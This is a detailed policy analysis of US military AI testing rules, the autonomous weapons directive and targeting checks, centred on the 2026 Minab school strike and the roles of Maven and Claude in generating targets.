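On 9 January 2026 the department issued its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, which put speed first. Two of its measures affect testing. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the department must adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of their release. The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI (GovCIO Media, *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*). Kane and Chaudhry confirm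 that the board's powers extend to testing requirements.

Federal statutes require operational and live-fire testing, so the board cannot abolish it. But the department wrote the AI manual itself, so the board could presumably waive the hidden test dataset, the model cards or the evaluation against the five principles, unless a statute also requires them. It is unclear whether the board has ever done so.

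According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth also set up a "barrier removal SWAT team" in the office of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and gave it authority to waive rules. The same under secretary approves developmental test strategies for the largest programmes, and so has to insist on adequate tests while leading an effort to remove barriers. Hegseth explicitly included test and evaluation among the areas where barriers should be removed.

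The 30-day rule is meant to bring in mostly generative models, which the manual excludes. The department has therefore set its tightest deadline for the systems on which its operational testers have the least guidance.

### The assurance pillar of the June memorandum

President Trump added further requirements on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which applies to the department, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. It replaced the Biden administration's 2024 rules on AI in national security and has four "pillars": adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under the assurance pillar, agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable and operates within the law. They must also use rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification.

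Under the memorandum's definitions, a system is reliable if it performs as required under given conditions, and robust if it maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including some outside its intended operating conditions. It is steerable if people can shape its internal behaviour towards set objectives, and controllable if they can monitor and correct it.

These terms only partly overlap with the 2020 principles. "Reliable" appears in both, and "controllable" covers much of "governable". Robustness was in the Defense Innovation Board's draft, but the department replaced it with effectiveness in 2020. "Traceable" has no clear counterpart, although it is the principle a checker most needs to follow an output back to its source. The memorandum addresses bias mainly by forbidding agencies to embed "ideological bias", which is a different problem from wrongly flagging one group of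 civilians more than another. The fourth pillar keeps commanders accountable but sets no error threshold, and the obligations it lists chiefly concern free speech, surveillance and the civil liberties of Americans.

The most concrete testing provision required the Secretary of Defense, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days, by 3 October 2026. It is unclear whether they met the deadline. The methods had to go to two White House officials for review and would be published only "where appropriate", and some of the material may be classified, so the absence of a published document would not prove that the deadline was missed. Until the methods are published, outsiders cannot tell whether they cover language models or contain the performance limits that the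 department's manual lacks.

### Whether the principles still stand

The five principles appear to remain in force, though in a weaker position than before. The department's 2020 announcement now carries a notice that it belongs to a "historical collection" and may be out of date, but this archiving label does not repeal anything. The June memorandum doesn't mention the principles, but it instructs agencies to bring all relevant policies into line with its own four pillars, which gives the department an occasion to revise or drop the principles. The January strategy also uses the phrase "responsible AI" in a new sense, with more weight on the objectivity of models and less on checks throughout a system's life.

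The testing rules are more firmly established. A software instruction that took effect in September 2026 still directs testers to the department's 2024 instruction on operational testing, from which the AI manual derives. The department has also continued to write test rules. *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026) reported in March that the department had issued a manual on cyber testing during development.

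Two people who worked on the earlier policies see less of a break than the administration's language suggests. Jack Shanahan, who founded Project Maven and headed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center when the department adopted the principles, told Breaking Defense (*Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*) that the memorandum emphasises the right things about testing and control. But he warned that speed without proper testing was "a catastrophe waiting to happen". Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who helped write the Biden-era policies, found more continuity than change.

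### Speed against testing

The administration argues for speed on the grounds that delay has its own disadvantages. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, argues that speed decides who wins in the AI era and that the department must keep pace with American industry. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* adds that good AI can protect troops and make operations precise enough to reduce harm to civilians. Slow testing also poses a practical difficulty, because vendors replace their models so often that a year-long evaluation could end after the model had left service.

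If a new system identifies targets better than the staff and software it replaces, every month of delay exposes people to avoidable mistakes. But establishing that it is better requires a test. The argument for rapid deployment is strongest for low-risk uses, such as drafting routine documents, where users can discover faults without much harm. It is much weaker for target nominations, where a fault may come to light only after a strike.

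Kane and Chaudhry accept that the department was right to remove many of the old barriers, but they object that it did so without building the capacity to evaluate the systems it fields. In May 2026 it increased the number of AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, and they see no matching growth in test facilities, staff or legal advice. They also report that the department missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, which could have provided some evidence that the faster approach was working.

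They think generative AI makes the problem worse, because one model performs many tasks and changes constantly, so a single test before fielding soon goes out of date. They cite the HalluLens benchmark, in which leading models gave invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. These figures are a limited guide, because the benchmark dates from April 2025, so the models are old, and because answering factual questions from memory is a different task from summarising intelligence reports supplied by the user. The wide range is more informative than either number. A good result on one task is little evidence of how a model will do on another, so the department would have to test each model on the task it will perform.

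Kane and Chaudhry also doubt that shorter tests will speed up adoption. They argue that if nobody has worked out how a model fails, operators will learn to distrust it and work around it. Elsewhere they worry that fluent recommendations with exact coordinates will make operators too trusting. Both could happen, even to the same operator, who might trust a model too much before a serious mistake and too little after it. Either way, operators would benefit from knowing which tasks the model performs well.

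Some of their criticism of the June memorandum goes too far. They say it sets a one-month deadline for new models, but its public text only requires agencies to make advanced models available "without delay". The 30-day rule comes from the January strategy. They also object that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance and provides no money. It does make named officials responsible for the standard test methods. But their objection holds on who will do the testing, because the memorandum doesn't specify who will apply those methods to each system or who can reject one that fails. It also makes a planned AI test range depend on available funds.

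### The stricter rule for AI-generated code

The department is more cautious when AI writes software. Its instruction on *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), effective from 8 September 2026, is also meant to speed up delivery and encourages developers to use AI, but it classes AI-generated code as "unverified input". A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety. All AI-generated code must go through the same or similar review and security testing as code written by hand, and reviewers must look specifically for logical errors, subtle bugs and safety problems. Developers remain fully accountable for the result. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used.

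This tests the system and also checks its output. Each critical change needs its own approval, so the developer cannot rely on the coding tool's good record. The department's testing rules for AI-enabled systems assign no such starting status to a target nomination. Tests under these rules measure how often the system is right and how well people work with it, while targeting procedures cover the check on an individual target. Code is also easier to check than a target nomination. A reviewer can run code in a safe environment before anyone depends on it and can usually reverse a bad change, but a commander can't try out a strike that way.

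The instruction also has a broader rule that appears to cover generative AI. For each AI-enabled capability, the department's components must define measurable benchmarks, verify before deployment that the results are satisfactory, and keep monitoring the results in use. This partly fills the gap left by the test manual, although the components again choose their own benchmarks. They also use a risk-based review to decide which AI-generated changes need human approval beyond the required minimum, and they can apply for exceptions to any part of the instruction.

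## The US directive on autonomy in weapons

A separate US policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that can choose their own targets. Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved its replacement, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023.

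Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the directive grew from 15 pages to 24 in its new version, adding the department's AI ethical principles, a flow chart and a working group to support reviews, but no major new limits on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) also found no radical change, and called the directive an inadequate response to the risks.

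The Pentagon rewrote the directive partly because people had misread the original. A former official whose office did the rewriting recalls in War on the Rocks, a defence website, that campaigners seemed to think the department was stockpiling killer robots, while many people inside it thought autonomous weapons were prohibited. The directive sets out when a weapon needs an extra level of review, as the legal site Lawfare explains. It does not ban or approve any type of weapon.

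### The standard for human judgment

The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not use the phrase "human in the loop" or require a person to approve each strike. Autonomous weapons by definition choose targets without further involvement from an operator, so a rule requiring approval of every target would prohibit the weapons the directive was written to regulate.

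People can exercise the required judgment before they activate the weapon. Suppose a commander sends a munition to circle over a stretch of desert for an hour and attack any radar of a particular model. The commander has made a judgment about the area, the time, the type of target and the danger to civilians. Reviewers could accept that judgment as appropriate even though nobody will see the radar before the munition hits it, but they might reject the same plan over a city.

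Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes the standard as a risk calculation that depends on the weapon's function, the time available, the surroundings and the ways the weapon might fail. The department wanted this flexibility, but it makes compliance hard to check because two reviewers could reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon, and the directive offers no test for deciding which is right.

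### Which weapons count as autonomous

A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may search for, track and identify possible targets, determine when to fire, and steer the weapon, as long as the operator selects what to attack. A particular formation of enemy tanks can be a specific target group, but a type of tank cannot.

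Under these definitions, the Harpy would be autonomous, because people choose a class of radars and the munition finds one. The SPICE-250 in its standard use would be semi-autonomous, because the pilot assigns a target to each bomb. It could become autonomous if its users allowed it to attack something else when it could not find its assigned target.

The classification can also depend on how operators use a weapon. A homing missile that locks on after launch counts as semi-autonomous if operators use tactics that maximize the chance that its sensor will find only the targets they selected when it switches on. The same missile could strike something nobody selected if its crew fired it carelessly into a crowded area.

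### What testers have to establish

Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must go through verification and validation of their hardware and software, to check that they meet their specifications and suit their purpose. They also need realistic developmental and operational tests, whichever process the department uses to buy them. Testers must assume that the enemy will adapt and use feasible countermeasures, and must look for behaviour the designers did not anticipate. For a weapon that uses AI, tests must show that the AI is robust and that engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms with new data.

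Quick reprogramming lets engineers correct a fault discovered in combat, but it can also introduce a new one. The directive requires testing of any changes made after the first operational test, to confirm that critical safety features still work. Suppose engineers give the circling munition a new mode in which it resumes its search after losing a radar. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can order tests of that mode. If the update changes how the munition moves from one mode to another, the whole munition may need testing again. The service that owns the weapon must also monitor for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more tests. Several of these steps depend on instructions from the director, whose office Hegseth cut back in 2025.

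Tests must also provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If the weapon can't do so, it must break off the attack or get further input from an operator. These limits matter because a commander's judgment that a valley is free of civilians at noon doesn't cover the next valley, or the same valley that evening.

The services must certify that operators are trained to exercise appropriate judgment and use the weapon lawfully. They must review that training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the weapon's limits in realistic conditions. The controls must make clear which actions the operator performs, which the system performs, and how to switch functions on and off.

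The directive sets no numerical threshold for any of these duties. It calls for developers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. It does give the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversight of research priorities that include setting minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

The definition of an unintended engagement limits what the tests can reveal. It covers force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. If a commander mistakes a clinic for a command post and attacks it, a weapon that hits the clinic has struck its intended target, so a test programme built on this definition could record the strike as a success.

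### Approval before development and before fielding

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon that is not exempt before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering in the first review and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment in the second. The table summarizes the main points they must verify.

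| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design includes the necessary capabilities | Demonstrations show that the system, doctrine and training allow it |
| Time, area and risks to non-targets | The design respects the commander's limits and accounts for the risks | Not listed separately |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests assess performance in realistic conditions and show that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
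| Later changes | Not listed separately | A monitoring regime covers changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the full review |

In most programmes, formal development starts only after the preliminary design review, so early research needs no senior approval. But fielding includes any operational use, even of a prototype, so a unit can't avoid the second review by taking a weapon into combat and calling it an experiment.

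An approved weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures become substantially different from what the officials approved. The directive does not define "substantially". Because the comparison is with the approved version, a series of small software updates should count together, but this works only if someone tracks the total change.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewing officials have ever stopped a weapon or what evidence persuaded them to approve one. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through the review created in 2012. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that, after the rewrite, a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon.

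### Exemptions and the waiver

The directive exempts four groups of weapons from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, if they target only equipment and an operator can intervene to stop them
- weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, if they also target only equipment under an operator's supervision
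- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

The defensive exemptions have a practical basis because a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile. Exempt weapons still need tests and legal reviews, and programmes are supposed to document why the exemption applies. The services submit weapons for senior review, so the service that wants a weapon is also the first to judge whether the weapon needs that review. It can ask the working group for advice, but Human Rights Watch wants more clarity about who decides this.

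The department is shortening the remaining checks for counter-drone weapons, some of which could qualify for the defensive exemptions. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a department release reprinted by the St. Kitts Nevis Observer, describes a memorandum that says lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. The memorandum also bars the services from repeating a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Reusing a sound review should do little harm, but 10 days is short for examining software that has to distinguish a hostile drone from a civilian aircraft.

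In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials who conduct the senior reviews can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive them. A waiver removes the need for the two approvals but not the directive's separate testing requirements. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts.

### A recommended target and a piloted bomb

The directive does not apply to mines, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator guides manually. It also excludes cyber capabilities, which other policies govern, as Michael Horowitz explained in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). For targeting software, the most important exclusion is for systems that are not weapon systems.

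Suppose decision-support software marks a building as a command post. An analyst accepts the label, a commander approves the strike and a pilot drops a laser-guided bomb. The directive does not apply to the software, because the software is not a weapon. It does not apply to the bomb either, because it treats laser guidance as manual. If the pilot used a satellite-guided bomb instead, the directive might require tests of it. Those tests would check whether the bomb reached the right coordinates, but not whether the building there was a command post.

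The same software can fall inside or outside the directive depending on where it runs. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one that identifies potential targets and points them out to its operator. The directive therefore requires realistic tests and operator training for an armed drone that highlights trucks for its operator. It requires neither for a headquarters computer that highlights the same trucks for staff who send their location to another aircraft, even though a wrongly identified truck driver faces the same danger. The department's general AI testing rules may still apply to the computer.

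By the department's own account, much of its AI falls outside the directive's rules. In June 2026 an official said that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report republished by NDTV. The official may have meant this as reassurance, but it also means that most such software will never reach the senior reviewers.

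CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software-driven kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. This would close the gap, but three senior officials could hardly review every substantial update to software used across the armed forces. The department would also have to distinguish target nomination from ordinary intelligence analysis. A more modest change would extend the directive's testing and training duties to targeting software without requiring the senior review.

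### The update ordered in June 2026

In its memorandum of 5 June 2026, the White House ordered the Secretary of Defense to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. CSIS notes that this put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The update must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command and follow the memorandum's four pillars. The order does not set a new standard for human judgment or mention decision-support systems. The 2023 text reproduces the five AI principles in full, so the department will have to decide whether to keep them.

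No reissue was publicly known by 2 December 2026, three months after the deadline. Missing a deadline does not cancel a directive, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force. The department may have made changes without announcing them, as it did when it revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. Bloomberg did not report that revision until June.

### Proposals for sharper definitions

The basic definition of an autonomous weapon is less controversial than the public debate suggests. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) finds that the US Department of Defense, the ICRC and Human Rights Watch all use variations of it. Much of the confusion comes from terms the directive does not use. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz criticises the AI company Anthropic for referring to "fully autonomous weapons", saying that nobody knows what the phrase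 means.

Tan thinks a natural reading of the directive is that the US military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. But the directive includes a procedure for approving such weapons, and the Defense Department doesn't disclose the results, so readers can't tell from the text alone whether officials have approved any.

Tan's proposals concern the boundaries of the existing definitions. He first asks the department to state how narrowly an operator must define a specific target group. In his example, a brigade launches a swarm of drones to attack a formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance aircraft detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Tan asks whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If they do and the attack breaks the law of war, it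 is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible.

The current text partly addresses his point. If the drones attack any tank of the right model in the area, they are choosing from a class, which is autonomous behaviour. The harder case is a drone that estimates, perhaps wrongly, that a particular tank came from the original group. A sharper definition could require continuous tracking of each tank since the operator's decision, or set a time after which the drones need the operator's approval again. Either rule would help with the problem Sari calls individuation, but jamming could make both hard to follow.

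Tan also wants the directive to cover AI agents, software that plans and carries out multi-step tasks. Scale AI, a company that promotes their military use, envisions agents that combine incoming data and propose courses of action to commanders. Tan finds it unclear where such agents would fit in the directive. He expects autonomy to spread across networked platforms, which would make rules centred on a single weapon harder to apply. His proposal would require the department to classify these uses, but wouldn't by itself establish what checks each one needs.

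### Who would approve weapons under the planned command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone programmes together. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the target date for its first operations is 1 October 2027. Officials still have to discuss the command's acquisition powers with Congress, though according to their memo Hegseth can delegate existing authorities if Congress does not act.

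The reported plans do not transfer the senior reviews to the new command, so the same officials would still have to approve autonomous weapons outside the exemptions. Testing could change sooner, because a Senate proposal for a similar command would give it authority over operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. That command would help produce the evidence the senior officials use to decide, while having an interest in getting its own weapons approved.

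## US target checks and the strike on the Minab school

The US directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover most targeting software, so a building that software proposes as a target gets the same checks as one an analyst finds. These checks come from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting doctrine. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a school in Minab, in southern Iran, went through the US targeting process as a military site. The missile strike that followed killed more than 150 people.

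### The checks on a single target

The 2018 edition of the doctrine, the latest that the public can read, provides for the following checks.

| Check | Who does it | What they have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Target development | Intelligence and targeting staff | What the object does for the adversary |
| Vetting, for some targets | Intelligence agencies | Whether staff have understood that function correctly |
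| No-strike list | Targeting staff | Whether the object is a protected place, such as a school or hospital |
| Collateral damage estimate | Certified staff | How much harm the attack would do to civilians |
| Legal review | Military lawyers | Whether the attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement |
| Validation | A board or similar body | Whether the target still fits the commander's guidance, the law and the rules of engagement |
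| Positive identification | Analysts and operators | Whether the object is, with the required certainty, a lawful military target |

One wrong entry in a target folder can pass several of these checks because the lawyers, the board and the commander work largely from the folder. If it lists a school as a naval barracks, each of them can reason correctly and still approve an attack on the school. Staff estimating civilian harm would presumably count the people living near the supposed barracks but not the children inside.

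Vetting, the no-strike list and positive identification can bring in information from outside the target folder, but each has a gap. Vetting is only for doubtful or possibly civilian targets, and a building recorded as a military base appears to be neither. The no-strike list protects only the places listed on it. Positive identification depends on what the operators are trying to confirm. If they confirm only that a building stands at the recorded coordinates, the target will pass the check even if the building is a school.

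The military's commands also lack a common standard for positive identification. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, found that most commands had not carried out strikes recently and had to write much of their own guidance. It also doubted whether the Joint Staff had properly standardised the terms that intelligence and operations staff use for levels of certainty. The Joint Staff disagreed and asked the inspector general to delete that conclusion. Without agreed terms, planners can treat a target as confirmed when intelligence staff judged it only probable.

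Some commands can add a red team, an independent group that checks a plan for mistakes and considers how adversaries and others would see it. The department's 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm called for red teams to help prevent misidentification, sometimes as a set step in the targeting cycle. The Army reopened its red-team school in 2023 and later stopped paying for its instructors.

### The unpublished revision of April 2026

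The Joint Staff has revised the targeting manual twice since 2018, in September 2024 and April 2026, and has published neither version. The September 2024 edition was in force when the missiles hit Minab, so outsiders cannot compare what staff did in that strike with the exact rules they worked under. According to the inspector general, that edition incorporated lessons about civilian harm.

Bloomberg reporters reviewed the April 2026 text and quoted parts of it in the article that NDTV republished. In those passages, the Joint Staff tells the armed forces to "exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". In an appendix on earlier attempts to automate targeting, it adds that automation cannot replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for complying with the law of war and the rules of engagement, whatever tools they use. The quoted passages don't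 specify how much oversight is enough or what an officer must do before accepting an output.

The Joint Staff also suggests that AI could do some of the checking, because it "may quickly compare collected target data from multiple platforms to corroborate" the information. Software could do this well if the platforms had collected their data independently. It could, for example, find that a new satellite image contradicted an old report. But if the platforms all took a building's description from one database, their agreement would add no evidence that the description was correct.

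In a new chapter on the future of targeting, the Joint Staff looks beyond current practice, in which "a human initiates actions", to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The quoted text does not specify whether "actions" means pointing a camera, nominating a target or firing. The change matters most when staff are short of time, because a target that nobody has examined no longer waits for a person to start the action, which goes ahead unless somebody steps in. The Joint Staff also says that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but the revision does not supply them.

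A department official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September doubted that human approval is enough.

### A thousand targets in 24 hours

The campaign against Iran put unusual pressure on the older checks. According to Kane and Chaudhry, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used the Maven Smart System and Anthropic's language model Claude to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That was more than double the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days.

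Claude's exact role in this is uncertain. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* reports a narrower role than Kane and Chaudhry do: CNN's sources told Lyngaas that Claude and similar tools sifted data and flagged potential targets for commanders. Some of the 1,000 targets were probably in military databases long before Maven had a language model, in which case the software would have selected and ranked them but not discovered them. Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions", which is compatible with either account.

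In past conflicts, preparing lists of proposed targets, including assessing how each one served the operation's objectives, took staff hours, according to officials involved in the department's internal investigation of the Minab strike. Before the attack on Iran, they said, Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes. The officials spoke to Bloomberg for *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, carried by the Los Angeles Times (2026).

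People still had to check the results. Suppose one reviewer spends 30 minutes on each target:

$$1{,}000 \times 0.5 \text{ hours} = 500 \text{ reviewer-hours}, \qquad \frac{500}{24} \approx 21 \text{ reviewers}$$

Reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours, at half an hour each, would require 21 people working at any one time, or about 63 people on eight-hour shifts. If an intelligence analyst, an imagery specialist, a targeting officer and a lawyer each spent half an hour on every target, the reviews would take 2,000 hours and require about 83 people at any one time. The average over the whole campaign was lower, at about 342 strikes a day. If each strike had a separate target, one half-hour review per target would have required about seven people at any one time.

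A force able to hit 1,000 targets in a day could presumably find that many reviewers. It could also start reviewing fixed sites early. Six or seven people working ordinary shifts could complete the 500 hours in the ten days before the attack. But the officials said the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming assault in the final days of February, which shortened the time for finalising targets. They have not disclosed how long anyone spent on each target.

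Even very good checks would leave some mistakes at this scale. If reviewers let through one wrong target in every 1,000, about 13 of the campaign's 13,000 strikes would be aimed at wrong targets, assuming again that each strike had its own target.

Former commanders see a benefit in the software. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff often left information unexamined because they had too few analysts. Software that processes more of that information could uncover evidence that a target is civilian. It could also save analysts time, which they could use to look for such evidence themselves if commanders let them.

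### The strike on the school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The school's land had once been part of the base. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the two-storey building and its grounds.

The death tolls differ, partly because some sources count everyone killed and others count only children.

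| Source | All deaths | Children |
|---|---|---|
| UN and Iranian officials, March 2026 | At least 168 | More than 100 under the age of 12 |
| Iranian state media, as CNN reported in May | Not given | At least 168 |
| General prosecutor in Minab, early April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Bloomberg, September 2026 | More than 150 | At least 123 |

The first row comes from *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), which gives 168 as the total. The state media report gives 168 as the number of children, so one of the two has probably mislabelled the figure. The prosecutor's count, reported in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026), is the most detailed. It lists 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, the unborn child of one of the teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic.

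The Trump administration first tried to blame Iran. Weapons analysts then identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk missile, which Iran does not possess, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Officials told Bloomberg that some Department of Defense personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. The government had not publicly accepted responsibility when Bloomberg published their account in September.

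The site had changed long before the attack. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which Livingstone cites, dates the wall between the school and the base to between 2013 and 2016. Commercial images suggest that the separating walls and entrances were finished by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. In 2019 a US analyst logged changes at the site in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. That database, which supplies information for targeting, continued to list the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The entry was about nine years out of date, perhaps more, when Central Command used it.

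The age of the imagery is uncertain. *The New York Times* found that targeting officials relied on satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. But an image taken in 2019 should have shown the wall and the pitch. Either the officials used an older image, or the image showed the changes and nobody recognised what they meant. Newer imagery would have solved the first problem, but solving the second would also have required an analyst with the time and training to interpret it.

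Central Command's chief, Admiral Brad Cooper, ordered the internal investigation, which began in March. The officials who described it to Bloomberg blamed an accumulation of smaller failures rather than a single catastrophic decision. These failures included outdated intelligence, the rushed timetable, over-reliance on AI and cuts to the staff who work on protecting civilians. Their account is the fullest so far, but the officials spoke anonymously and withheld many details.

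A United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran reached a harsher conclusion in September. It held that the United States had failed in its legal duty to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that both this attack and a second US strike the same day, which killed 22 people in Lamerd, were war crimes, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Its findings are not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, and accused Iran of war crimes.

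The department has been slow to let anyone test these accounts. CNN found that the military had delayed an intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Officials said the main report had been nearly complete for months. In October, advisers to Hegseth indicated they would withhold it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. No release was publicly known in the weeks after the vote. Both chambers of Congress have drafted clauses to force the report's release.

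### Whether AI contributed

No public evidence shows that an AI system misidentified the school. The false description was in the military's database years before the war, and the coordinates came from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026). An early internal review attributed the mistake to human error. In May, CNN reported that it was still unclear whether AI had played any role.

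Bloomberg later reported that staff entered the site into Maven, still under its old classification, along with other potential targets, and that it emerged as one of the recommended targets for the first day. It remains unclear whether Maven's ranking software or Claude moved the site up the list, or whether a planner would have chosen it anyway because the Revolutionary Guard's navy was a high priority.

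The officials' more specific criticism is that some Central Command personnel using Maven expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear why. Palantir, which makes Maven, denied that it was responsible for the data in the system or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. It added that there was no evidence its software had caused the mistake.

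Both accounts may be true. Maven could have worked as Palantir intended while its users relied on it for a check it did not perform. If they took the absence of a warning to mean the data was sound, nobody may have felt responsible for checking its age. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government retains primary responsibility for data quality, but that users of such tools often expect something different from what the contract says. The department's test manual requires testers to find out whether users can predict a system's behaviour. A test that put a few outdated records into Maven and recorded who noticed could have exposed such a misunderstanding before the war.

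Natali Gbele, writing for Völkerrechtsblog, objects to treating "human error" as an alternative to AI involvement, because software affects what the last person in the process sees. She argues that commanders must verify the reliability of the system as well as the target. At Minab, commanders would have had to ask what Maven checked. A low error rate in recognising objects would not have answered that question, because software can recognise a building correctly and still attach an outdated description to it.

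### Which checks could have caught the error

Comparing the target with recent imagery was the most direct way to catch the error. According to reporting by *The New York Times* that Gbele cites, when information from the Defense Intelligence Agency is out of date, intelligence officers are supposed to consult the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which provides satellite imagery, and reassess the target. The walls, the pitch and the separate entrances would have given them good reason to doubt the classification. Staff appear not to have done this check adequately, which reports attribute to the pace of the war's first phase. But the target was a fixed building that had been a school for years, so the only urgency came from the planned date of the attack.

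Someone first has to notice that the information is old. The department could require every target folder to show the date of its newest image and when an analyst last confirmed the building's function, and could block approval if either date was too old. This rule would need no AI and take almost no time to apply.

Connecting the two intelligence systems might also have been enough. The person preparing the folder could then have seen the 2019 remarks and, even without proof that the building was a school, asked for a new image or sent the site for vetting. It is not publicly known whether any agency vetted the site. An agency that used only the main database to do so would have found the same wrong entry.

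The no-strike list would have worked if someone had put the school on it and staff had checked the target's coordinates against it. Legal review, validation and the collateral damage estimate were less likely to help, because the people doing them would have relied on the same false description of the building. A lawyer who asked when anyone had last confirmed the building's use might still have stopped the strike.

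Several targeting experts suggested to Bloomberg that the military could automatically check targets against public sites such as Google Maps. Software would take each target's coordinates, look up schools, hospitals and other civilian places at or near them, and send any match to a person. If it flagged 100 of the 1,000 targets and each took half an hour to examine, the reviews would take 50 hours, or about a day of round-the-clock work for two people.

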